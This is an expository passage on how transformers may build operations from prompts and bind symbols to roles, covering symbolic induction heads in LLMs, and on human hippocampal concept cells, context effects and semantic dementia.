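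An experiment could still show whether a transformation built from one prompt is a unit that also works for other prompts. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) describes such a test with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The hypernetwork received a few solved examples of one type of puzzle and generated weights for solving that type. These weights were almost as accurate on puzzles of the same type from other sets of examples as on the puzzle that came with the original examples, so they had evidently captured something general about the rule. Results were less clear when a puzzle combined rules that the hypernetwork had learned separately.

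Researchers could do something similar with a language model by giving it several countries with their capitals, saving the keys and values for those examples, and using them in runs with new countries. They would then repeat this with different examples. If "capital of" is in the transformation, the two sets of keys and values should have nearly the same effect on new countries, even though the vectors differ. They should also have little effect on questions about languages or currencies.

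A second condition would keep every vector but exchange the values that belong to different keys, which would change the function. In the small head with "France", exchanging the two values changes the output for the query (1, 0) from (1.46, 0.81) to (0.54, 2.19). A probe applied to each key and value separately would recover the same information as before. If the model could no longer name capitals, the relation would depend on how keys and values are paired. The experiment would need a control in which researchers exchange values in prompts that don't ask for capitals, because the exchange might disrupt the model in general.

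The outcome isn't obvious, because function vectors can restore much of a model's performance on a task without any examples in the prompt. This suggests the examples' keys and values may matter only until the model has identified the relation, and that static weights then apply it. Giunti and Garavaglia's papers contain no experiments on these questions.

### The conjecture about the cortex

Giunti and Garavaglia also suggest that the brain may work similarly. They point out that one nerve cell can change the strength of a connection between two others. In an axo-axonic synapse, for example, the output fibre of one cell contacts the output fibre of another and alters how much signalling chemical it releases. This resembles a network whose output sets another network's weights, although the biological effect is not necessarily multiplication.

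From this they conjecture that if the language areas of the cortex process a sequence of words in parallel, let the words affect one another, and build some of their transformations from the current input, then the brain does this with an architecture similar in relevant respects to the transformer's. They call this Conjecture T. Their reason is that no other architecture is known to combine all these features.

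Neither the condition nor the conjecture has direct evidence yet. A synapse that can modify another shows that brains could build temporary weights, but it doesn't show that they use them to understand language. Speech also arrives one word at a time, and a fast-weight network can process words in that order, updating its matrix after each one. It can produce the same outputs as attention without softmax when that attention processes the whole sequence in parallel. A brain could therefore have temporary weights without the parallel processing that the conjecture assumes. Giunti and Garavaglia leave the comparison with cortical anatomy to a planned Part 2.

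## Abstract rules: symbol-like processing inside transformers

If a transformer can build operations from its prompt, it may be able to apply a rule to tokens it has never seen together. Suppose a prompt contains the triples "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by the unfinished triple "ks ixe". The next token should be "ks", because the last token of each triple repeats the first. Researchers call this rule ABA. Under ABB, the last token repeats the middle one, so the answer would be "ixe".

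A model can learn that "Paris" goes with "France", but nothing it learned about "ks" and "ixe" helps it complete the triple. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, almost 100 million pairs can begin a triple, far too many to learn one by one. The rule therefore seems to need variables, A and B, that can stand for any token, as x and y do in the knowledge base's rule about capitals. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants on patterns of this kind and used the results to argue that human minds process symbols.

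A system that uses variables also has to bind them, which means keeping track of what each one currently stands for. Plain sums of vectors can't do this, because adding the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" gives the same result whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog.

### Binding words to roles

Smolensky's tensor products solve this problem by giving each role, such as subject or object, a vector of its own. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) traces them to a paper he published in 1990. To bind a word, or filler, $f$ to a role $r$, the system takes their outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. It then adds up the results:

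$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Suppose that *dog* is (1, 2), *man* is (3, 1), *subject* is (0.6, 0.8) and *object* is (0.8, −0.6). The verb would need a role too, but two words are enough to show the method. For "dog bites man", the sum is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

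Multiplying $T$ by a role vector recovers the filler. With *subject*, the result is (3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = (1, 2), which is *dog*. The formula is the same as for fast weights and for the memory that ROME edits, with roles as keys and fillers as values. Recovery is exact here for the same reason: the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
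| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the two word vectors | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Rows of the tensor product | (3, −1) and (2, 1) | (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4) |
| Tensor product times *subject* | (1, 2), *dog* | (3, 1), *man* |
| Tensor product times *object* | (3, 1), *man* | (1, 2), *dog* |

Right angles between the vectors make recovery simple but aren't essential. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) notes that recovery can still be exact as long as no vector in the set is a linear combination of the others, although the system then has to multiply by a different set of vectors.

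Tensor products answer part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a network's patterns have no meaningful parts. Each of the four numbers in $T$ depends on both words, so none of them means *dog*, but one multiplication recovers *dog* exactly. The representation is also systematic because both sentences use the same fillers and roles.

### A transformer built by hand

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, showed how a transformer could follow abstract templates. They wrote a program as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and used a compiler to turn the rules into weights instead of training the transformer.

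In one of their tasks, the prompt shows "B C V D E" becoming "D E V B C" and then gives "F G V J K L". The answer is "J K L V F G", because the template swaps whatever is on either side of V. The strings can have different lengths, so the network must find out where each one begins and ends. It records this in separate sections of each token's vector, which the researchers call registers:

| Symbol | F | G | V | J | K | L |
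| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the template | left | left | divider | right | right | right |
| Begins a part | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Each layer carries out one rule. The match between query and key tests the rule's condition, and the value carries out its action. For example, when the network has just written "J", the query matches a symbol that follows "J" within the same part. That symbol is "K", so the network copies it. After "L", nothing matches, so other rules determine which part came next in the example's answer. It was the divider, so the network copies "V".

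The registers are the simplest case of a tensor product, in which each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The researchers also show that the method would work with roles spread over all the numbers in the vector. But unlike a standard transformer, the network has no feed-forward layers, and each query attends to one perfect match instead of mixing several values.

Smolensky and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on such templates. The prompts contained one, two or four strings, each one, two or four symbols long. The table compares the hand-built network with one of the trained transformers.

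| Test | Built by hand | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts like those in training | 100% | 99.97% |
| Symbols not used in the training templates | 100% | 0.7% |
| Strings of seven symbols | 100% | 69% |
| Seven strings to rearrange | 100% | 22% |

The trained network had encountered the unfamiliar symbols only in prompts that required copying a single symbol. Its failure suggests that it had learned what to do with particular symbols rather than a rule that applies to any symbol.

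The hand-built network shows that attention can carry out such rules, but not that training produces anything similar. Smolensky and colleagues say their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". The program needs 29 layers, while trained transformers do the task with many fewer, so they probably don't use one layer per rule. The construction also doesn't allow a symbol to appear twice in the same question or answer, or a template to contain smaller copies of itself.

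### Signs of binding in trained networks

Some trained networks seem to bind fillers to roles. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) found that tensor products could replace the vectors that recurrent networks used to encode sequences of digits. Smolensky and colleagues describe a later experiment on a network that turned commands into actions. When researchers subtracted the contribution of "twice" from its vector for "jump twice after run left" and added that of "thrice", the network produced the right actions for "jump thrice after run left".

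Transformers can bind in a simpler way, because each token has its own hidden state. If a model adds a role vector to the hidden state for "dog" and another to the one for "man", the two bindings stay separate. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence of this in prompts that say where two people live. The model adds one label to the first person and their home, and another to the second person and theirs. It can then answer a question about one of them by finding the home with the same label.

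The evidence from weights alone is weaker. In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) point out that multiplying a vector by a matrix can also mark its role. They found that GPT-2's matrices consist of vectors almost at right angles to one another, as this kind of binding requires, but large random matrices have the same property. The researchers also showed that sums of word embeddings resemble the incoming weights of many neurons in the first layer, which is evidence that GPT-2 combines concepts but not that it assigns them roles.

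### From tokens to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in models that already follow abstract rules. Given two complete triples of random tokens and the start of a third, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right token 95% of the time. The researchers propose that three groups of attention heads do most of the work:

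1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each triple. At the second "iac", such a head attends to the first "iac". It takes from there mostly the token's position, not its identity, so the attention update represents something like "same as the first", which is the variable A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each complete triple, find A there and predict A again.
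3. In later layers, retrieval heads use A to find the first token of the unfinished triple, and copy "ks".

To test this, Yang and colleagues patched activity between two prompts with different rules but the same answer:

| | Triples in the prompt | Rule | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt 1 | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Prompt 2 | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ABB | ks |

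If a head carries the answer as a token, patching its output from prompt 2 into prompt 1 should change nothing, since both answers are "ks". If it carries a variable, the model should apply ABB to prompt 1, and its answer should move towards "ixe". Patching the early and middle heads did move the answer towards "ixe", even though it is the wrong answer to both original prompts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished triple. Patching the later heads then changed which token the model favoured.

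When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads in any one group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all of the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same result.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly the same heads that produce function vectors. Across all heads, scores for symbolic induction had a correlation of 0.86 with scores for producing function vectors, but only 0.11 with scores for ordinary induction, which continues a sequence by finding an earlier copy of the current token. A function vector for ABA may therefore be the prediction "A next", which later heads turn into a token.

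In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel supports this account with interventions on three model families. With only one example in the prompt, accuracy was 17%, but patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised it to 88%. Adding a function vector to prompts without any examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%, as long as the retrieval heads were intact. The weights for following the rule evidently already exist, and the examples mainly activate them. In a companion paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, patching the induction stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common.

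Yang and colleagues found all three groups in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The older GPT-2 models did badly at the task and had no clear abstraction heads. The same three stages also appeared in puzzles about letter sequences and in analogies based on synonyms and opposites. But heads that mattered for one kind of verbal analogy often didn't matter for the other, or for the triples. The models seem to have several mechanisms with a similar design rather than one general rule interpreter.

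### What makes the variables emerge

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to say which part of their training or design produces these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on only the rules. Their standard model was a 12-layer transformer the size of GPT-2 small. Each five-token prompt contained a complete triple and the first two tokens of another, and the model had to predict the sixth token.

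They measured whether a model represents the rule separately from the tokens. At the last token of the complete triple, they averaged the hidden states over 1,000 ABA prompts to get $e_{ABA}$, and did the same for ABB. Then they changed the hidden state $h$ for a new ABA prompt to

$$h' = h - e_{ABA} + e_{ABB}$$

in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the same change of vector switches the rule whatever the tokens are.

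Vocabulary size made a large difference. Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy on new prompts:

| Tokens in the vocabulary | Number of rules | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

The models with 50 or 100 tokens and two rules solved the task without a general representation of the rule. With so few tokens, a model can succeed by learning statistics about particular ones. When training continued long after the model had mastered the task, its flip rate also rose sharply. A much smaller two-layer model had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task with 50 tokens, possibly because it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had also found that two layers are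 enough to learn an abstract template.

Li and Webb then made the statistical solution easier by using half of the tokens only as A and the other half only as B. This let a model recognise ABA from the last token of the triple, without comparing it with the others. In the test, the halves swapped roles. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with a large vocabulary still answered correctly, even though the shortcut would have worked throughout their training.

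The design of the transformer mattered much less. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate was 100% both when each position had its own feed-forward weights and when queries, keys and values all came from one matrix. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product between queries and keys. Even a feed-forward network with no attention reached 100% in all five runs, but it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. So none of the transformer features changed or removed in these tests is necessary for this kind of rule representation.

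Not every network develops everything Yang and colleagues found. Li and Webb's transformers learned abstraction heads but neither symbolic induction heads nor retrieval heads. They kept the two tokens of the unfinished triple in separate parts of the hidden state, one for A and one for B. Depending on the rule, they rotated these parts so that the right token reached the output. This resembles a tensor product with A and B as roles. Li and Webb suspect that transformers need more varied rules to develop the missing heads. The prompts were also short and always had the same layout, which makes the task easier for a network without attention. Nobody knows yet how that network represents the rule.

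### Exact or approximate symbols

These results could mean that a model implements symbols exactly, with variables that contain no information about the tokens they stand for, or that it only approximates them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads mostly reflected the variable but also contained some information about the token. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded from this that the model probably approximates symbol processing. In the later version, they leave the question open, because a decoder trained on one set of tokens could tell ABA from ABB with over 98% accuracy on tokens outside that set, so part of the heads' output may be fully abstract.

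Accuracy alone can't settle this, since an approximation can give perfect answers. In the example with "dog" and "man", suppose the role vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.3. Multiplying by *subject* then gives *dog* plus 0.3 times *man*, or (1.9, 2.3). The nearest word is still *dog*, so the answer is correct even though the vector is a mixture. With an overlap of 0.6, the result is (2.8, 2.6), and the nearest word is *man*, which is the wrong answer.

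The errors should be more informative. Renaming every token in a knowledge base, one to one, changes only the names in the conclusions, so if a model processes symbols exactly, its errors should not depend on which tokens are used. It may fail when a prompt is too long or has too many variables, but it should fail as often with "ks" and "ixe" as with familiar words. A model that only approximates this should make more errors when two tokens have similar vectors, or when a familiar association conflicts with the rule. If the unfinished triple is "capital France", the rule ABA requires "capital", but a model in which the tokens' meanings interfere might sometimes answer "Paris".

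By this test, some small trained networks clearly don't process symbols exactly. Smolensky and colleagues' trained transformer failed when the symbols changed, and Li and Webb's models with small vocabularies failed when tokens exchanged roles. For large models, the crucial evidence is missing. Yang and colleagues patched only prompts that Llama answered correctly, so their interventions don't explain the 5% it got wrong. Researchers could check whether the induction heads predicted the right variable in those cases. If they did, the error must have occurred later, when the model turned the variable back into a token.

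Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same. Errors that depend on the tokens therefore wouldn't distinguish a model's reasoning from a person's. If such errors rule out exact symbols in language models, they may rule them out in people too.

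## Nerve cells that respond to one person or place

Some nerve cells in the human brain give much the same signal for a person whether the person appears in a photograph or as a written name, a little like a token in a knowledge base. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) described cells that fired to very different photographs of one person, landmark or object. The best-known cell responded to photographs of Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some in her Catwoman mask, and to her written name.

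Later experiments also tested spoken names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites results for a cell that fired in response to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The cell was in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories. A face and the sound of a name share no sensory features, so the cell must respond to something more abstract than either. Researchers call such cells concept cells.

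*An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that these cells are grandmother cells, each devoted to a single person. The term comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon cures a man of his obsession with his mother by removing the several thousand cells that respond to her, and then starts looking for grandmother cells. Since then, researchers have mostly used the term for a theory they reject. The cell that responded to Oprah Winfrey doesn't fit the theory well, because it also responded, though less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

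### What it takes to find such a cell

The recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs don't control. Surgeons implant electrodes for about a week to find where the seizures start, and they choose the sites for medical reasons only. Fine wires at the tips pick up the firing of nearby cells, and software distinguishes the cells by the shape of their electrical pulses.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, describe how they then search for responses. The patient sees more than 100 pictures, usually for half a second each and 15 times in mixed order. The pictures show celebrities, landmarks and the patient's own friends and relatives, because familiar subjects trigger more responses. In 21 sessions with nine patients, the researchers recorded 737 cells, or about 35 per session. (Almost half of these "cells" were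 really signals from several cells that the software couldn't separate.)

These numbers make it very unlikely that each concept has exactly one cell. If a share $a$ of all cells responds to any given concept, a session with $n$ cells and $s$ pictures of different things should produce about $n \times s \times a$ responses. Suppose that the region has 10 million cells and that the researchers record 35 of them and show 100 pictures:

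| Cells that respond to each concept | Expected responses per session |
| --- | --- |
| One in 10 million | 0.00035 |
| 0.2% | 7 |
| 1% | 35 |

If only one cell responded to each concept, researchers would need almost 3,000 sessions to find a single response. They find responses far more often, so a patient with one known cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston almost certainly has many others.

The percentages in the table are a published estimate. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) cites 2006 work by Waydo and colleagues, who considered it plausible that 0.2% to 1% of cells respond to a given concept, or 2,000 to 10,000 in every million. The true share could be lower, because researchers choose pictures that are likely to get a response and the wires don't detect cells that stay silent.

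Sampling also makes cells look more selective than they are. If a person has 20,000 concepts and a cell responds to 0.2% of them, it responds to 40. But once the cell has responded to one of 100 pictures, the chance that it responds to none of the other 99 is

$$(1 - 0.002)^{99} \approx 0.82$$

as long as the pictures are unrelated. In about four cases out of five, a cell with 40 concepts would seem to have only one.

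### The same person in two stories

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. Rey and colleagues tested whether human concept cells do the same. For each session, they chose two people or places, at least one of which had triggered a response, and wrote two stories about each. In one story, the narrator is travelling at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who likes his shirt. Patients learned the stories from a series of pictures, each with a sentence. They then saw only the picture showing when the story took place, such as Christmas, and had to retell the rest. They repeated this 10 to 15 times.

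While patients learned the stories (encoding), 33 cells responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. For 32 of these cells (97%), the response didn't differ significantly between the two stories. The researchers could also test 22 of the cells during recall. None changed its response with the story, although six no longer responded clearly more to one person or place than to the other.

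The other 704 cells might have responded to a combination, such as Jackie Chan at the waterfalls, but the researchers found no more such cells than chance would produce. A decoder that used all the cells could tell which person or place a story was about, but not which of the stories it was:

| Decoder accuracy (chance is 50%) | Person or place | Story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | 84% | 46% |
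| Recall | 75% | 45% |

Both stories about Jackie Chan used the same photograph of him during encoding. The recall results are important because the decoder could still identify him without the photograph, from about 2.5 seconds before the patient said his name.

Context had somewhat more influence in a larger study by Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. Sixteen patients compared two pictures according to a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?". Of the 597 cells that fired more for particular pictures, 73 (12%) also changed their firing with the question. One cell that responded to a picture of a hamburger fired more when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life.

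The results of 3% and 12% are compatible, because one exception among only 33 cells is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%. Bausch and colleagues also showed each picture about 30 times with each question, so they could detect smaller changes. Both studies found few or no cells for specific combinations. In the larger one, only 50 of 3,109 cells responded to a particular picture together with a particular question. A partly overlapping group of 200 cells tracked the question, and most of them had no preferred picture. The brain may therefore store a meeting with Jackie Chan at the waterfalls by linking cells for Chan with cells for the waterfalls, without separate cells for the meeting.

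Other researchers have reported cells for single events. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, found cells that were active both when patients formed a particular memory and when they recalled it. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in their review *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, object that such studies compare only one learning trial with one recall trial, and that patients may have just thought of the same concept both times.

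A code for single events could also be too sparse for most experiments to detect. In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025) analysed 736 hippocampal cells from patients trying to recognise items they had seen before. These items produced more very strong responses than new items did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers excluded the strongest 0.25% of responses. Rey and colleagues recorded only about 35 cells per session, so they could easily have missed such rare responses.

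### Pointers to details in the cortex

Arruda and Quian Quiroga illustrate their view of concept cells with a pupil whose teacher says that Paris is the capital of France. At first the pupil remembers the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later only the fact remains. In their account, the hippocampus quickly links the unrelated parts of the scene, and the cortex stores the details and the organised knowledge that lasts. Concept cells supply the items to be linked. They act as pointers to the areas of cortex that contain the details and contain none themselves, so a cell for Jennifer Aniston would not record that she is an actress or a woman.

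A pointer of this kind is similar to Wikidata's code Q90 for Paris. The choice of cells seems arbitrary, since neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things, and the meaning depends on what the cells connect to. But two linked items in Wikidata have entirely separate codes, whereas two linked concepts in the hippocampus can share cells. The cell for Jennifer Aniston also fired to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another cell responded to aeroplanes and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who was in the film *Airplane!*

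New links can form within hours. When researchers repeatedly paired a picture that made a cell fire with one that didn't, some cells began to respond to both. If the new picture only reminded the patient of the old one, the cell should fire later than it did to the old picture. In about half the cases there was no measurable delay, which suggests the cell had come to respond directly to the new picture.

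The best evidence that the details are stored elsewhere comes from brain damage. To treat the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M., surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories of events, but he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Researchers later attributed his slight problems with meaning to damage further forward, in the anterior temporal lobe. If his concepts had been stored only in concept cells, he should have lost far more of them.

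Evidence that the cells retrieve details from the cortex is less direct. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* relies mostly on recordings, which can't show what would happen without the cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* at least suggests how the links could last. In patients who had learned a story, the cells for its concepts fired together again during deep sleep, close enough in time to change the synapses between them, but not in the order of the story. The cells had responded to their concepts before the patients learned the story, so learning seems to connect existing pointers rather than create them.

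### Similar faces or related people

Quian Quiroga and his colleagues explain a cell's response to two people by a link between those people in the patient's memory. But the cell might also respond to both because they look alike. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports cells in the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala that seemed to respond to such resemblance. In an early version of the study, patients looked at 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. The researchers compared the cells' responses with the vectors that an artificial network trained to recognise faces produced for the same people. Some cells responded to several unrelated people whose vectors were close together. These "feature neurons" might be a step between the visual cortex, which represents what a face looks like, and the cells that represent who it is.

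Arruda and Quian Quiroga make several objections:

- The patients saw each photograph only once.
- A response had to be just two standard deviations above a cell's normal activity. If activity follows a bell curve, chance alone exceeds that level about 2% of the time, or for about one celebrity in 50.
- The regions of face space that supposedly drove the cells had odd shapes, and the cells responded weakly to many faces inside them and strongly to many outside.
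- Cells that responded to a single person did so after 438 milliseconds, much later than visual recognition.
- People who look alike may also be connected in the patient's mind.

The argument about timing is the weakest of these. In the experiment with the two stories, information about the person began to rise about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared and peaked at about 500. Concept cells also respond late, and a late response can still depend on what a face looks like. The worry about chance is more serious, but later work partly addresses it. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* extended the feature account from faces to objects, using 3,173 cells and four experiments. It found the same kind of code in all four experiments and confirmed it with pictures that the researchers had not used to find it.

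Looks are hard to separate from meaning because similar-looking objects often belong to the same category. This is a problem for some standard examples of concept cells. One cell responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who are fair-haired actresses of about the same age. The cell that responded to aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen is better evidence for a remembered link. So is one that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, two very different-looking men who both fought Sylvester Stallone in the *Rocky* films, but not to Stallone. Visual features also can't explain why a cell responds to a spoken name. But Cao and colleagues claim only that some cells encode features, and the hippocampus and amygdala could contain both feature cells and concept cells. Researchers could tell them apart by testing a cell with the names of people whose faces it responds to, and with strangers who look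 like those people.

### Word meaning across many cells

Recordings made while people listen to ordinary speech give a very different impression of the hippocampus. Yan and Hayden describe a study at Baylor College of Medicine in which researchers recorded 498 hippocampal cells while 15 patients listened to six stories from a radio programme, a total of 7,346 words in 47 minutes. The researchers used an encoding model, a regression that predicts each cell's firing from the language model GPT-2's vectors for the nouns in the stories.

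The meaning of a noun was spread over many cells. The researchers could often use the activity of the whole group to work out which word a patient had just heard. Words with similar vectors in GPT-2 also tended to produce similar patterns of firing, and the match improved as the researchers included more cells. It did not improve with more cells when they simulated concept cells, with 0.2% to 1% of the cells responding to each word.

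To measure how selective a cell is, let $p_i$ be the share of its firing that goes to word $i$ out of $n$ words. The normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log n}$$

is 0 if the cell fires to a single word and 1 if it fires equally to all of them. With four words, shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% give 0.79. The real cells averaged 0.91. A cell that fires at random would also have a high score, but these cells carried more information about each word than the simulated concept cells did.

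Most of the cells were polysemantic, like the neurons in language models that respond to unrelated things. When Yan and Hayden's group sorted the activity into 13 patterns, the words that drove each pattern most strongly were related in meaning for only one pattern. For eight patterns, the words were no more alike than random words, and for four they were less alike. The researchers also predicted each cell's response to 50,000 nouns and found several peaks in unrelated areas of meaning. These peaks are less direct evidence because the patients heard only a small part of that list, but a second model that favours narrower responses gave the same results. Yan and Hayden see the findings as support for superposition in the brain, but a polysemantic cell is no better proof of superposition than a polysemantic neuron in a model.

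A cell's preferences among words also depended on context. In all 15 patients, they differed more between two stories than between two halves of the same story. About a quarter of the cells seemed to carry meaning only when the model included the effect of preceding words on a cell's response to the current one. The relations between words were more stable. Two nouns that produced similar patterns in one story tended to do so in another, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

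Two other studies also found effects of context. *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues, 2026) found that the response to a word depends partly on the words before it, and that the influence of those words correlates with attention in AI models. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reported cells in the prefrontal cortex that responded to a word according to its meaning in the sentence.

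### Why the two kinds of recording disagree

Yan and Hayden don't think their results refute concept cells. They suggest that single pictures without context favour cells that respond to one concept, while natural speech, in which thousands of concepts pass quickly, favours a distributed code. The picture and speech experiments differ in several other ways that could produce the same contrast.

The studies differ in what patients saw or heard. Picture studies use particular people and places that the patient knows. The analysis of the stories used all nouns, most of which don't name anyone, so a cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston would have nothing to respond to unless a story mentioned her.

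The speed of the stories could also make a cell look less selective and more dependent on context. The stories had a new word about every 0.4 seconds, but the cells in the picture experiment carried the most information about a person half a second after the picture appeared. At that delay, a cell's response to one word would overlap with the next word. This overlap can't explain everything, because the researchers could still identify individual words.

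The two results also come from different selections of cells. The claim that 97% of cells ignore context is based on 33 cells out of 737, which the researchers found by first looking for pictures that made some cell fire. The averages from the stories include cells of every kind. If the share of concept cells were the same there, about 22 of the 498 cells would be concept cells, too few to change an average much. Even those would probably respond to dozens of concepts each, if the estimate of 0.2% is right. Concept cells may then differ from polysemantic cells only in how many concepts they respond to, and screening with 100 pictures is a poor way to count those concepts.

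"Context" also means different things in the two experiments. Jackie Chan is the same person at the waterfalls as anywhere else, but a noun such as "bank" can stand for different concepts in different sentences. A cell that always responds to the same concept should therefore respond to the word only some of the time. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* reports, for example, that while patients read, cells that preferred a particular noun fired again when a pronoun such as "she" referred back to it. Their response to "she" depended on context because they kept responding to the same person. Ambiguous words probably don't account for all the changes between stories, but nobody has yet measured how much they contribute.

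The two groups could settle much of this by testing the same cells with both pictures and stories. They would use pictures to find concept cells, then play the patient slow stories that often mention the people those cells respond to, in varied situations. If the cells fired at each mention and at little else, the distributed code would be mainly in other cells. If they also fired reliably at unrelated words, the tests with pictures would have captured only a small part of what those cells do.

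## Semantic dementia: the loss of concepts after brain damage

In semantic dementia, general knowledge is lost first, whereas H.M. kept most of his after losing his hippocampus. The disease slowly destroys tissue at the front of the temporal lobes, often on one side more than the other. Patients still speak fluently and grammatically, but they say less and less of substance. According to *An update on semantic dementia*, they can repeat a word such as "violin" or "caterpillar" without knowing what it means. They lose the meanings of less familiar words before those of common ones.

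Patients also do badly on tests of what colour things are, what sounds they make and how people use them, even when the tests don't involve naming things or understanding words. The disease must therefore damage either the concepts themselves or something that every way of accessing them depends on.

Patients usually retain knowledge of the typical case. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient, JL, for two years. At first he could list almost as many animals as healthy people can, but hardly any breeds of dog. Later he called every four-legged animal a cat, a dog or a horse. He could still sort living things from man-made objects long after he had trouble with narrower groups, though eventually he confused even those two. Similarly, when reading aloud, patients pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "hint", as if it followed the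 usual rule.

### One patient over four years

*Autobiographical memory in semantic dementia* (Maguire, Kumaran and colleagues, 2010) describes AM, a retired merchant seaman who was 70 when he first came to the clinic.

| Test | Nov 2001 | Early 2002 | Oct 2003 | Autumn 2004 | Oct 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming pictures | 4/30 | | | | 0/30 |
| Picture vocabulary | | 110/150 | | 56/150 | |
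| Matching words to pictures | | 39/40 | 35/40 | 32/40 | |
| Reading regular words | 37/39 | 39/39 | 38/39 | 35/39 | |
| Reading irregular words | 37/39 | 35/39 | 32/39 | 27/39 | |

AM called weeds "rubbish plants" and potatoes "bread". Yet in 2004 he redecorated and rewired his kitchen.

To test AM's memory of his own life, his wife chose 75 family photographs from eight decades. He saw 25 of them in each of three yearly brain scans, mixed with similar photographs of events he had no part in. He recognised 23, 25 and 23 of his own. At the first scan he could relive the events about as well as a healthy man of his age, but he recognised only 10 of 25 famous public events.

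AM's personal memories then became less vivid, and four months after the last scan they had collapsed, with his interview score for recent events falling from 8 out of 9 to 0. The interview's reliance on language put him at a disadvantage, but his wife also noticed the change. His case is not the exact opposite of H.M.'s, because AM's left hippocampus had already shrunk by the first scan. What was left of it still became active when he looked at his photographs.

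### Patients who lose one category

Other kinds of brain damage can affect some concepts much more than others. *Facilitation of Function and Manipulation Knowledge of Tools* cites several patients who, after strokes in the left hemisphere, had trouble recognising man-made objects but not animals. Some people who have had herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, do worse with living things than with man-made objects.

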